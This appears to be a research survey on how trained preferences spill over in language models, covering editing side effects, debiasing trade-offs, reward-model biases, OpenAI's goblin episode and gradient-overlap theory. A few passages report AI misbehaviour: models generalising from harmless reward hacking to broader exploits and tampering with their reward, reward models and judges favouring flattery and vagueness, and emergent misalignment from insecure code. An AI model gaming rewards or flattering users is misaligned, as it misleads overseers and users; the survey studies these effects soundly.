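The locality results are much worse than the averages for ordinary facts. Every answer that clearly states the original opinion scores at least 1, so a mean of 0.08 means that at most 8% of the answers did so. The fall in the score therefore can't be explained just by the model giving less evidence. LoRA was even more destructive, since it also removed nearly all trace of other people's opinions on the issue.

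The score shows that Harris's other opinions disappeared from the edited model's answers, but not what replaced them, so it doesn't establish that the model now treats her as a conservative. The model may have reversed all her opinions, which would be political spread, or it may have repeated the edited sentence whenever her name came up. Repetition is a good candidate, at least for ROME, because MEMIT causes leakage between facts about the same subject. Asking about issues on which the parties agree would help distinguish the two explanations, because a change of political side should not change those answers.

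The edits in Cao and colleagues' experiment change a model's record of somebody else's opinion. An edited model could state that Harris opposes a tax and still support the tax when asked for its own view. Cao and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast their data with earlier datasets on models' own leanings. They didn't ask the edited models for their own views on the issues, so the experiment can't show that a model's own preference changed too.

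Other researchers have edited a model's own moral attitudes. *CounterMoral* (2026) compares three editing methods with two forms of fine-tuning on moral judgments, and suggests that editing could have the advantage of avoiding side effects. But *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) reports that a single edit to an AI agent's ethical behaviour shifted its moral conduct in other scenarios, which gives reason to doubt that advantage.

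### Does removing one bias make others worse?

Social biases are a better test than recorded opinions because they are tendencies of the model itself. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to remove one type of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured all four. They tested four techniques for each type of bias on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, for a total of 160 interventions.

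Only one of the four techniques, BiasEdit, edits the weights. It trains small networks to calculate a weight change that makes a stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally likely. The simplest technique is a prompt that tells the model to avoid stereotypes. The other two work on the model's internal activity while it runs. They compare the activity for pairs such as "He is" and "She is", extract the main direction v in which the pairs differ, and remove it:

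h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the activity at one position, and v has length 1. Logit steering does this in the second-to-last layer, and activation patching, as Chand and colleagues use the term, does it in the last five layers.

They tested the results on StereoSet. One of its items begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers three continuations: that he doesn't speak English, that he went to college and is a teacher, and that dogs have funny tails. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage on which it finds at least one of the two meaningful continuations more probable than the irrelevant one. A combined score, ICAT, multiplies the two qualities:

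ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The combined score improved significantly for the target dimension in 33 of the 160 interventions (20.6%). It worsened significantly in about 151 of the 480 tests on the three other dimensions (31.5%). Chand and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that models learn about religion, race and gender from texts in which the subjects occur together, so a change to one disturbs the others. They call the result "no free lunch", after a 1997 theorem about optimisation algorithms. Under the theorem, an algorithm's gains on some problems come with losses on others, but this doesn't imply that reducing a model's gender bias must increase its religious bias.

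The side effects of these interventions look more like general damage than a trade between biases. In a trade, the target should usually improve while the other biases get worse. But the target's stereotype score fell in only 35% of interventions with logit steering, 42.5% with activation patching, 45% with prompts and 72.5% with BiasEdit, or 49% overall. The combined score on profession also fell by nearly the same average amount when profession was the target (3.16 points) as when race was (3.20 points).

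ICAT combines the stereotype score and the language modelling score, so ICAT alone doesn't show which one changed. If a model's stereotype score stays at 60 while its language modelling score drops from 90 to 80, its ICAT falls from 72 to 64 although its bias hasn't changed. Language modelling did get worse on average in seven of the ten models, and generally by more in the smaller ones.

Religion had the largest swings in both directions, which Chand and colleagues take as a sign that it is closely entangled with the other dimensions. They also suggest that the swings may be large because StereoSet has only 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race. A single changed answer therefore moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points for religion and 0.1 for race.

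Some of the tradeoffs may still be real. Chand and colleagues plotted stereotype scores alone, which don't directly reflect loss of coherence, and found many cases in which the targeted dimension improved and others got worse. But they don't report the share of off-target tests that improved significantly, so we have no figure to compare with the 31.5%. They also had no negative control, such as removing a random direction of the same size. Without one, we can't tell how many of the side effects had anything to do with the relation between the biases.

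### Cases where other biases improved

Two studies from 2026 found the opposite. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, debiased five small models on gender and race only. They fine-tuned each model to make its predictions as similar as possible for prompts that differ only in a word for a group of people, such as "woman" or "man". They then tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that also measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence and has the same ideal score of 50.

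The table of results covers seven categories that the training left out, such as religion, age and disability. Of the 35 scores for these categories, 26 improved by moving closer to 50 and 9 moved further away. In the French model CamemBERT, for example, the score for disability went from 62 to 77. The average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 to 9.7 points for the seven categories, and from 6.3 to 3.0 for gender and race.

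Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, based their method on psychological research on prejudice. Their training examples show a biased statement and then work through steps such as recognising the stereotype, considering why it may be wrong and replacing it. After training on examples about gender, Llama 3.1 8B also showed less bias in other dimensions, by up to 14.8%. Elsewhere, the paper gives this figure in percentage points. All five psychological strategies they tried reduced bias in dimensions outside the training data.

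One plausible reason Raj and colleagues' results differ from those of Chand and colleagues is that Raj's model learns rules that apply to religion as much as to gender, such as "treat people the same whatever group they belong to" and "check for a stereotype before answering." Chand and colleagues remove the direction that separates "He is" from "She is." That direction has no obvious bearing on religion, so removing it can at best leave religious bias alone. Some versions of Raj and colleagues' method also have the model revise its first answer by following the steps again. In those versions, part of the improvement on new dimensions comes from the model applying a general instruction as it answers, not from a learned preference spreading.

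The choice of benchmark may matter just as much. A model that chose sentences at random would score 50 on CrowS-Pairs, which counts as perfectly unbiased. It would also score 50 on the combined StereoSet measure, where the best possible score is 100. The same general damage could therefore appear as less bias in Lan and colleagues' study and as harm in Chand and colleagues'. Lan and colleagues did check whether BERT kept its language ability, and its average on a standard set of tasks barely changed (79.2 before, 79.1 after). But they fine-tuned BERT on those tasks before scoring it, which could have repaired some of the damage. Random choice can't explain all the results, because some scores went well past 50, such as BERT's score for religion, which fell from 71 to 44.

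Raj and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they tested reasoning separately and compared their method with BiasEdit. In Qwen3.5-27B, BiasEdit achieved low bias only with a substantial loss of reasoning accuracy, while their method reduced bias and kept reasoning accuracy at or above its original level. Reducing one bias therefore doesn't have to harm the model's other abilities, and some of the harm that Chand and colleagues measured probably came from their techniques.

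## Do reward models spread preferences in the same way?

Editing and fine-tuning change a language model directly, but developers often change its preferences through a reward model instead. A preference can then spread twice, first from the comparisons in the reward model's training data to its scores for quite different answers, and then from those scores to what the language model writes, even in situations where nobody applied the reward.

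### What a single comparison teaches

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If a reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, the formula gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred. If the annotator chose that answer, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way more strongly.

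The annotator's choice doesn't come with a reason. To see what the reward model learns from it, it helps to write the score as a weighted sum, r = w · f, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) does. Here f is the list of numbers with which the model represents the prompt and answer, and w is a list of weights. If training adjusts only the weights, one step of size η changes them by

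Δw = η (1 − P)(f_chosen − f_rejected)

Training therefore changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two answers. For example, two explanations of black holes might be equally accurate, but only the winner is playful and compares the black hole to a goblin. Suppose playfulness and goblins each count as one feature, present (1) or absent (0), and all weights start at zero, so P is 0.5. A step of size 1 raises both weights by 0.5. The weight on accuracy doesn't change, because the answers were equally accurate. A dry answer that mentions a goblin now scores 0.5 more than the same answer without one, which gives it a 62% chance of winning under the formula.

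If the annotator only wanted playfulness, the reward model's new preference for goblins is spillover. Comparing a playful answer without goblins to a dry one with a goblin would correct it, but the data may contain no such pair. How far the preference spreads to other creatures depends on how the model represents them. If raccoons share 0.6 of the goblin feature, mentioning a raccoon now adds 0.3 points to an answer's score, giving it a 57% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical answer. Editing one fact in a language model affects other facts in much the same way, through the overlap between their keys. Real training usually changes the representation as well as the weights, so the overlap can also change during training.

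*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal judgment as one that gives weights near 1 to the qualities that matter for a particular comparison and near 0 to the others. But the label records only which answer won. Good qualities also tend to occur together, since a better answer is often more helpful, more correct and more coherent, so ordinary comparisons give little evidence of which quality mattered.

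*RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models adjust their preferences to the prompt. Each item has four answers in different styles, each with a prompt written to suit it. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits a request for the precise legal meaning, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Three models from Skywork, a widely used series of open reward models, preferred the suitable answer in 65 to 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In the remaining pairs, about a third, they preferred an answer in a style the prompt didn't ask for.

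### Lists, jargon and vague claims

The goblin example works only if a reward model learns to favor whatever happens to accompany a good answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions would have any side effects of rewriting. They used 100 questions per feature, asked three people to judge each pair, and compared the majority's choice with the scores of four Skywork reward models.

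On average, the reward models clearly favoured responses with these features (a correlation of +0.36 between a feature's presence and the model's preference), while people mildly disliked them (−0.12). Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, while the trained models preferred the list version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. This gap is weak evidence that the models exaggerated a preference in their training data, because people also liked the lists in the rewritten pairs and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of them. The jargon results are stronger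 evidence. Annotators had chosen the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, barely above chance, but the models learned a preference for jargon that most people didn't share.

The comparisons may not be the only source of these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and these general-purpose models favoured vague answers too. They chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models were close to that rate. The comparisons do have some influence, however, because adding training pairs that count against a feature reduced the reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness.

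Some learned preferences are stranger than a preference for jargon. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine guesses about which features a reward model favours. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. Annotators probably wanted neither, so these preferences probably spread from something they did want.

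### From true statements to political ones

Jargon and lists are matters of style, but the economics experiments raise a question closer to whether a reward model also carries a preference from one subject to another. In the most direct test of this, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, then had them score political opinions.

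Each reward model was trained on one of four collections of facts: science questions, claims about entities in Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models. The models came in three sizes and started from Pythia, an open family of language models without post-training. Each combination of collection and model size was trained on five splits of the data. The political test had 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

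Fulay and colleagues checked two simple explanations for the lean. The fact collections might have contained political content, but the researchers found it in at most about 2% of the examples and removed those before training. True and left-leaning statements might also share a style, such as using fewer negations. To test this, they trained a simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean for the facts written by language models but not for the other three collections, so style doesn't explain most of the result.

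The lean also varied by topic. When the regression coefficients are added up, left-leaning statements about labour unions score 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones, and those about renewable energy score 0.11 higher. Right-leaning statements score 0.03 higher on taxes and 0.15 higher on the death penalty. A general preference for left-leaning statements would not produce this pattern by itself. Climate and energy are partly scientific subjects, so training on scientific facts could plausibly favour the side that cites the science, but that would not explain the result for labour unions.

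The experiment has no baseline that shows how much of the lean came from learning about truth. A Pythia model has no reward score before training, so there is no initial lean to subtract. Training a second model to prefer falsehoods would add little, because swapping every label in the Bradley–Terry formula reverses the scores. A better control would be a model trained on the same statements with the winner of each pair picked at random. If such models also leaned left on average, the lean would have little to do with truth. The lean could also come from the political statements themselves, since GPT-3.5 wrote both sides and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual.

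The answer here also depends on how a researcher asks the question. Fulay and colleagues found a left lean in three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models, including versions of two of those three, on American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores for the possible answers into a distribution and compared it with the answers of different groups of people. The closest match was with Southerners with less formal education, and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matches. Both findings can be right, because a reward model that gives the possible answers similar scores produces a fairly even distribution. That distribution would resemble a group whose members disagree with one another, whatever side the model tends to favour.

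### Love, freedom and the base model

If the comparisons contain almost no politics, a reward model's preference about politics probably comes from the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied this with one-word answers, which are short enough that every possible answer can be scored. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had used two reward models to score answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data, but one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom".

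To test whether this was a fluke, Christian and colleagues gave 54 prompts to ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The models scored words from a dictionary psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words.

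The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families favoured communion over agency, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Their ten highest-scoring words included on average five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves, before any reward training, by looking at the probabilities they gave to the words. They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. If model 2 is what you would get by training model 1 on some reward, then, up to a constant for each prompt, that reward must be

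r(x, y) = β · log [π₂(y given x) / π₁(y given x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer and β a scaling constant. They weighted this by how likely the two models were to use each word, so that words which neither would ever write didn't dominate. The reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama then had "Freedom" at the top of a vocabulary of 85,517 tokens and "Love" second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

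The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using the same settings and data for both base models. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. When they varied the size of another dataset from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones did, and their gap with the Llama-based models remained even with the most data. Two reward models from other developers still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved much of the base model.

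*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect. Reward models gave slightly higher scores to text from their own base model than other reward models did. Training data mattered there too, since models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favoured text from Tulu models.

These results show that a reward model starts out with preferences, and that training on comparisons about other things only partly overwrites them. They also suggest that its associations come from the base model, which supplies its initial representations. In the worked example, the raccoon's value depended on how much its representation overlapped with the goblin's. But Christian and colleagues measured how highly the models scored certain words, not which words' scores rose together after training. A direct test would train a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model to favour a word such as "loyalty" and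 check whether the scores of different related words rose in each.

One of their side experiments came close to this and found no spread. To check their measure, they fine-tuned a small Gemma language model to answer the "greatest thing" prompts with one of ten words related to authority, such as "duty", "hierarchy" and "obedience". Words on the authority list rose on the measure, but words for care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity did not. This is only weak evidence against spread to neighbouring values. The measure multiplies each change by the word's probability, so a rise from one in a billion to one in a million would barely register. Training also repeated 360 very similar examples 50 times, so the model probably learned a short list of permitted answers more than a respect for authority.

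### An average of zero can hide two opposite biases

A reward model's scores on related subjects can differ not just in size but in direction. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models the sentences from StereoSet, the test of stereotypes that Chand and colleagues used on language models. For each of 2,123 items, they recorded whether the stereotype or the anti-stereotype scored higher. They report the result as log-odds, with positive numbers for a preference for the anti-stereotype. Converted to percentages, the figures for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model are:

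| Type of stereotype | Items | Log-odds | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.56 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.32 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.29 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.42 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.04 | 49% |

The model favoured stereotypes about gender and profession and avoided those about race. These preferences cancelled out, so the model looks almost perfectly neutral in the last row. It also seemed to avoid stereotypes about religion, but with only 78 items, that result could be chance. The pattern for gender and profession is common. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the anti-stereotype.

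Many of these models avoid racial stereotypes but not gender stereotypes, which we wouldn't expect if an aversion to stereotypes spread evenly through the whole category. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested finished models rather than training their own, so we don't know whether the training data discouraged racial stereotypes in particular, or discouraged both kinds but was effective against only one. The base model seems to matter here as well. Higher-ranked reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion more, but this difference disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same base family.

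Reward models that avoided stereotypes sometimes also preferred irrelevant sentences to relevant ones. When the choice was between a stereotype and an irrelevant sentence, four of the five models studied closely chose the stereotype in 87 to 95% of pairs, since it at least followed from the context. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes most and preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. Across the 16 reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more also tended to have a weaker preference for relevant sentences (a rank correlation of 0.63). An aversion to stereotypes may have spread to any sentence about the group in question. But when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B preferred the relevant sentence like the others, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypes also disappeared, so part of the effect came from the format of the test.

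Two tests of the same bias can disagree. ArmoRM-8B showed no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. A more serious problem for measuring spread is that opposite changes can cancel out in an average. An experimenter who trains a reward model on one bias and reports the average change in the others could find no spillover even though one related bias has improved and another has got worse.

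### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

A reward model's preferences matter mainly because developers use them to train language models. Under the usual objective, which maximises the reward minus β times the distance from the original model, the best possible result is

π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the original model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an answer with a goblin scores 0.07 more than the same answer without one, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the goblin answer by e^0.7, or about two. A small bonus can therefore have a large effect. But the formula applies to each prompt separately. Where the reward gives goblins no bonus, the odds should not change.

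Reward models did so in the goblin case, which OpenAI reported in April 2026. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

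Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explains part of the difference, since it asks for playful language, but it doesn't mention goblins.

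OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Like the annotator in the black hole example, OpenAI had wanted playfulness, but the reward also favoured the mentions of creatures that often accompanied it.

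The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but found that mentions of the creatures rose over training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without it. By the formula above, they should have risen only with the prompt. The language model had instead learned something closer to a bonus for the word itself, regardless of the prompt.

The measured size of the spread depends heavily on whether the scale is absolute or relative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of answers with a goblin doubled from 4% to 8% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. The spillover ratio would be about 0.01 in percentage points and 0.94 in log-odds. The first figure is closer to what a typical user would notice, while the second better shows how little the model had tied the habit to the Nerdy prompt.

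Later training then strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some high-reward answers that mentioned goblins became examples, and the next model mentioned goblins more readily. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. By then OpenAI had retired the personality and removed the reward for creatures, but GPT-5.5's training had started before the company found the cause.

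The case is good evidence that a preference can spread from one context to another, since the same words became more common where the reward did not apply. It is less clear how they spread, because the model may have generalised during reinforcement learning, or reused answers may have carried the words across. OpenAI describes both processes but doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have helped to separate them. An informal test on the forum LessWrong, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, suggests that the habit depends on the question. When its author asked each model ten times for a single word, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never.

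### Did the preference spread from goblins to raccoons?

OpenAI's search of the fine-tuning data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as habitual words. Before launch, the company added an instruction to Codex that groups them together. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* quotes the instruction, which rules out these creatures and "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the request. This can look like spread by similarity of meaning, with goblins as the target and trolls and raccoons as neighbours.

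OpenAI's report doesn't establish that the preference spread from some creatures to others. It describes the reward as favouring metaphors with creatures in general, and the published audit figure covers only "goblin" and "gremlin". If the reward also favoured raccoons, then training taught that preference directly. Frogs are an exception, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This counts against an equal preference for every animal, but it fits both a reward that never favoured frogs and a preference that spread only to some creatures. OpenAI could test for spread by checking whether the Nerdy reward favoured raccoons. If it didn't, and raccoons still became more common, the preference had spread between concepts.

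An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by deliberately adding a bias to the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one bias towards certain wording and another towards answers that praise themselves. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that misses what the developer wanted. In both cases, the biased score kept rising after a certain point in training, while a score without the bias fell or levelled off. The resulting models did worse than normally trained ones on tests of the skill they were supposed to learn. On a general test judged by a language model, some hardly declined, perhaps because the judge had similar biases. The same set-up could settle the raccoon question if the experimenter rewarded only the word "goblin" and counted mentions of every other creature.

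There is better evidence for spread between different ways of earning a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on demonstrations of harmless reward hacking. The models then found new ways to exploit the scoring in settings they had not seen, and some went on to misbehave more broadly. In another experiment it covers, models that succeeded at easy forms of gaming were more likely to move on to more serious forms. In some cases they tampered with the reward itself, without being trained to do so.

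The tricks in such experiments can be unrelated in meaning, but the scoring rewards all of them, so a model that moves from one to the next has learned something about how to score well. A model that writes "goblin" too often may have learned a preference for creatures, which should extend to trolls and persist when the reward changes. Or it may have learned to write whatever scores well, in which case it should soon switch to lists and jargon if a new reward model overrates them.

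## Why does a preference spread?

Researchers explain the spread of preferences in two main ways. The first is that the weights that produce a model's answers about tea also help produce its answers about coffee, so a change made for one can alter the other. The second is that models learn in pretraining which opinions, tastes and habits go together in people, so a model may treat the training answers as evidence about who is talking and answer other questions as that person would. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list ordinary learning from the data as a third possibility. This also depends on what the model's internal processing of the training examples has in common with its processing of other questions, so it fits best with the first explanation.

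### What one training step does to other answers

Let f(x) be a model's preference score on question x, such as the log-odds of choosing tea over water. The gradient ∇f(x) lists, for every weight in the model, how quickly the score rises as that weight increases. A training step that raises the score moves the weights θ along this gradient:

Δθ = s ∇f(x)

Here s is a small positive number that depends on the learning rate and on how far the model's answer is from the training answer. The new weights also change the score on any other question x′. For a small step, that change is the sum over all weights of how far each one moved times how strongly it affects x′:

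change in f(x′) ≈ ∇f(x′) · Δθ = s ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

Training on x therefore changes the answer to x′ in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. The change in f(x) itself is s ∇f(x) · ∇f(x), so the spillover ratio is

ratio = [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)] / [∇f(x) · ∇f(x)]

The formula for how an edit about Messi affects other texts has the same form, with keys in place of gradients. So does the formula for how much of the goblin's bonus the reward model also gives to the raccoon.

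A model with two weights is enough for an example. The gradients below are invented, and s is 0.1. Each score compares the item with water, so that tea and coffee don't compete directly.

| Concept | Gradient | Inner product with tea's gradient | Change in score | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea (target) | (2, 1) | 5 | +0.5 | |
| Herbal tea (near neighbour) | (2, 0) | 4 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
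| Bicycles (unrelated) | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee (opposed) | (−1, −1) | −3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

If the model was indifferent at first, it now picks tea 62% of the time, herbal tea 60%, bicycles 50% and coffee 43%. The preference for bicycles doesn't change, even though both weights affect it, because the effects of the two weight changes cancel out. How far a preference moves depends on the length of its gradient as well as the direction. A neighbour with the gradient (4, 1) would have a ratio of 1.8, so it would move further than the target.

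The step size s doesn't appear in the ratio, so a smaller step size makes a new preference weaker but no narrower. The rule also predicts that training in the opposite direction reverses every change, so herbal tea loses 0.4 when tea loses 0.5. The spreadsheet stories don't fit this prediction well, because the liking for spreadsheets spread to logic tasks much more than the dislike did. But the stories about dislike were narrated differently and therefore had different gradients, so training on them wasn't simply the opposite of training on the stories about liking.

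The rule strictly applies to only one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests how well the first step predicts the rest in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For 75 groups of questions unrelated to programming, the paper measures how much more probable a misaligned answer was than a good one. The inner product between the gradient of this margin and the first training step on insecure code correlated at about 0.8 with the change in the margin over the next 375 steps.

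Most of that success comes from the fact that any training easily changes the answers to some questions. When the same code was presented as teaching material, the first training step gave almost the same pattern across questions, and the difference between the two was only about 7% of their shared effect. Adjusted for step size, a first step on harmless chat pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than a first step on insecure code did. The gradients therefore predicted well which answers would move, but not which training data would make a model misbehave.

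### When spillover is unavoidable

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples has to change its answers to a separate population of questions that the trainer didn't mean to affect.

The gradients at the training examples span a set of directions in which training can easily move the weights, which Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space. A step of length 1 in some direction v changes the answers in the other population by a certain amount, which they square and average. The tangent-space overlap γ comes from the direction in the tangent space where this average is smallest:

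average of (∇f(x) · v)² ≥ γ² for every v of length 1 in the tangent space

If γ is above zero, the trainer can't move the weights in any of these directions without affecting the other population. For a model with one output, the theorem then gives a minimum for the spillover:

½ · average of (new answer − old answer)² ≥ c · (γ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

Here ‖r₀‖ is the size of the model's initial error on the training examples, which is also the size of the change the trainer wants. The number σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter the answers to those examples, and c is a constant. The formula leaves out a factor for the scale of the outputs.

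The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model, f(x) = θ · x, whose gradient at x is x. To remove an error of size ‖r₀‖, the weights have to move by at least ‖r₀‖/σ. Gradient descent moves the weights only along combinations of the training examples' gradients, so the movement stays in the tangent space. For any movement of length d in that space, the mean squared change in the other population's answers is at least γ²d². Substituting ‖r₀‖/σ for d gives the bound. In a nonlinear model the gradients change during training, but Awasthi and colleagues show that the resulting errors are too small to cancel the effect if the weights don't move far.

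In the linear case with a single training example, the left side of the bound is half the square of the intended change, multiplied by the average squared spillover ratio from the tea table. If herbal tea, bicycles and coffee are equally common in the other population, that average is (0.64 + 0 + 0.36)/3, or one third. Because the ratios are squared, coffee's fall adds to the average just as herbal tea's rise does. The average would also be the same if bicycles had a ratio of 0.8 and herbal tea had a ratio of 0. So the theorem gives a lower bound on the total amount of change, but it doesn't imply that concepts with similar meanings change most, or in which direction they change.

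The theorem applies to training with squared error, whereas language models usually train with a loss based on token probabilities. It also assumes that there are few training examples and that the weights change little. More examples add directions to the tangent space, and γ depends on the direction that affects the other population least, so the guarantee gets weaker. This matters for experiments such as *Story Imprinting*, which used thousands of stories.

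Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression and small neural networks. The most complex network had one attention layer and took inputs of 80 numbers. They pretrained the models on two kinds of data, changed the labels of a few examples of one kind, and measured how the answers for the other kind changed. Spillover increased as the two kinds of data shared more directions. Penalizing changes to the weights made those changes smaller, but substantial spillover remained where the overlap was large.

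In another test, Awasthi and colleagues moved the second kind of data further from the first by making the inputs larger and more spread out. Spillover grew, which they take as evidence that closeness can't explain it. But in a linear model, doubling an input doubles its gradient, and so the change in the model's answer to it. The result therefore counts against ordinary distance as a measure of relatedness, but not against similarity of direction, which is closer to what people mean by similar concepts. Nobody has yet calculated γ for a large chatbot and compared it with how the chatbot's preferences spread, and Awasthi and colleagues call for a more detailed study in real language models.

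### One direction for many preferences

For the gradients of two preferences to overlap, the model has to use some of the same machinery for both. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a good candidate in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose repeatedly between pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, including mathematics problems, fiction and harmful requests, and converted the choices into a score for each task. They then looked for a single direction w in the model's internal activity h that would predict these scores:

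predicted score = w · h + b

On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations fell slightly, to 0.83 and 0.87, on topics left out when fitting w. A separate model that only encodes the meaning of the text predicted the scores less accurately, so w seems to capture more than a task's topic.

The direction also affects which task Gemma chooses. Gilg and colleagues added w to the activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. The model's chance of picking the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the intervention. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

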